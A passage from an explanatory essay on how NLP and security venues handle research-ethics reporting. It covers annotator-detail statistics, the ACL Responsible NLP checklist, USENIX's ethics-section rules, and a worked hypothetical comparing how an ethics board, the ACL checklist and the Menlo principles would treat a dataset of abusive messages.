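| How the team recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines for annotators | 34.1% |
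| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Many papers also left out annotators' pay. Papers on subjective and social topics, including hate speech, did not consistently report more than others, even though annotators' backgrounds matter most for those topics. Papers that used annotators to judge a model's output reported less than papers that built datasets.

A language model extracted these details. Its answers matched those of individual human readers 74.8% of the time, compared with 79.2% between two human readers, so the figures are approximate. The team also chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation, which may make reporting look better than it is. But a paper that doesn't mention training may still have used well-trained annotators. The audit's main categories don't include consent, board approval or content warnings, so it can't show whether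 those have improved since Shmueli and colleagues' count.

The ACL introduced its checklist in 2022, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved as a result. They scored each task by the share of relevant details that the paper reported. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, went up slightly in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist caused a substantial immediate improvement. It may have formalised habits that were already spreading, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects a checklist alone to change practice.

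Stricter enforcement gets authors to write something about ethics. In 2024, when most security authors could choose whether to discuss ethics, Hantke and colleagues found ethics-related terms in 22.3% of papers at the four leading conferences. Many papers on subjects such as cryptography raise few ethical problems, so this figure is not a compliance rate. USENIX Security then made an ethics section mandatory for 2025. It rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing.

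When a conference requires an ethics section, authors may write one without thinking through the ethics of their research. Several researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues feared that too much regulation would lead to mere compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the text. For its 2027 conference, USENIX no longer requires the section but strongly encourages it. The organisers expect papers that use established methods to need little ethical analysis, and want to save the effort for new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper.

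The ACL instead publishes completed Responsible NLP checklists with accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can compare the answers with the paper and see which questions were left blank. Misleading answers can lead to rejection. In one *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), the answers on intended use, identifying information and documentation are all blank. They may be blank because authors who neither use nor create data can skip these questions, but readers can't tell that from the blanks alone.

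*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* shows how little an ethics statement can contain while following the usual form. Its statement is about 120 words long. It calls for caution with the examples, but mainly affirms the ACL's ethics policy and notes that the data is public. It doesn't mention an ethics board or the welfare of anyone who read the material. An author could truthfully answer "yes" to the checklist's question about risks and point to a statement like this, but reviewers would decide whether it was enough.

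### One dataset under three sets of rules

Suppose a team collects 6,000 sexually abusive messages about adult women from an open forum and another 2,000 from a stolen but publicly downloadable copy of the forum's private inboxes. Two students will label the messages, and the team wants to train a filter and release the dataset. The table shows how the American rules, the ACL checklist and the Menlo principles would probably apply.

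| Issue | American ethics board | ACL checklist | Menlo principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open posts | Probably no authority | Explain how the team looked for names and removed them | Consider the women as well as the writers |
| Stolen messages | Possibly exempt | Give a legal basis for using them without consent | Justify using them or leave them out |
| The two students | Probably workers, not subjects | Report warnings, recruitment and pay | Reduce the harm to them |
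| A harasser searches the released file | Relevant only if the board has authority | Discuss the risk | Reduce the risk before release |
| When the rules apply | Before the work begins | When the team submits the paper | Throughout |

The disagreement is sharpest over the stolen messages. They were private when people wrote them, so a board could decide that they involve human subjects. It could also exempt the project because the messages are now public, or because the team will remove the names. The team could then report in its checklist that a board had found the project exempt. Readers might think somebody had weighed the harm to the women, when the board had only decided that it didn't need to consider that harm.

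The Menlo principles don't give a single answer either. Beneficence may favour using the stolen messages, because private abuse could differ from public abuse, and a filter trained only on public posts might miss it. Respect for persons counts against using them, since neither the writers nor the women agreed. Under the fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, the theft itself is a further concern. In its guidelines, USENIX asks authors in this position to explain which argument they followed and why. NeurIPS could be stricter, because its code prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity", which might cover a dataset made partly from stolen messages.

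A better option than using the stolen inboxes would be for the team to invite women who have received such messages to donate them, explain what will happen to the data, and let them withdraw it later. This would be slower and would probably produce fewer messages, and the donors might not be typical. But the board would have authority over the project, because the team would be dealing directly with the women and collecting information about what had happened to them. A reviewer could then ask about consent, storage and support before anyone opened a message.

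The plan to release the file would still be a problem because the Menlo principles favour restricting access, while the NeurIPS dataset track generally requires publication. The team could publish a set of invented messages as its main contribution and keep the donated messages as a private test set. It would then have to show that a filter trained on the invented messages also works on the donated ones.
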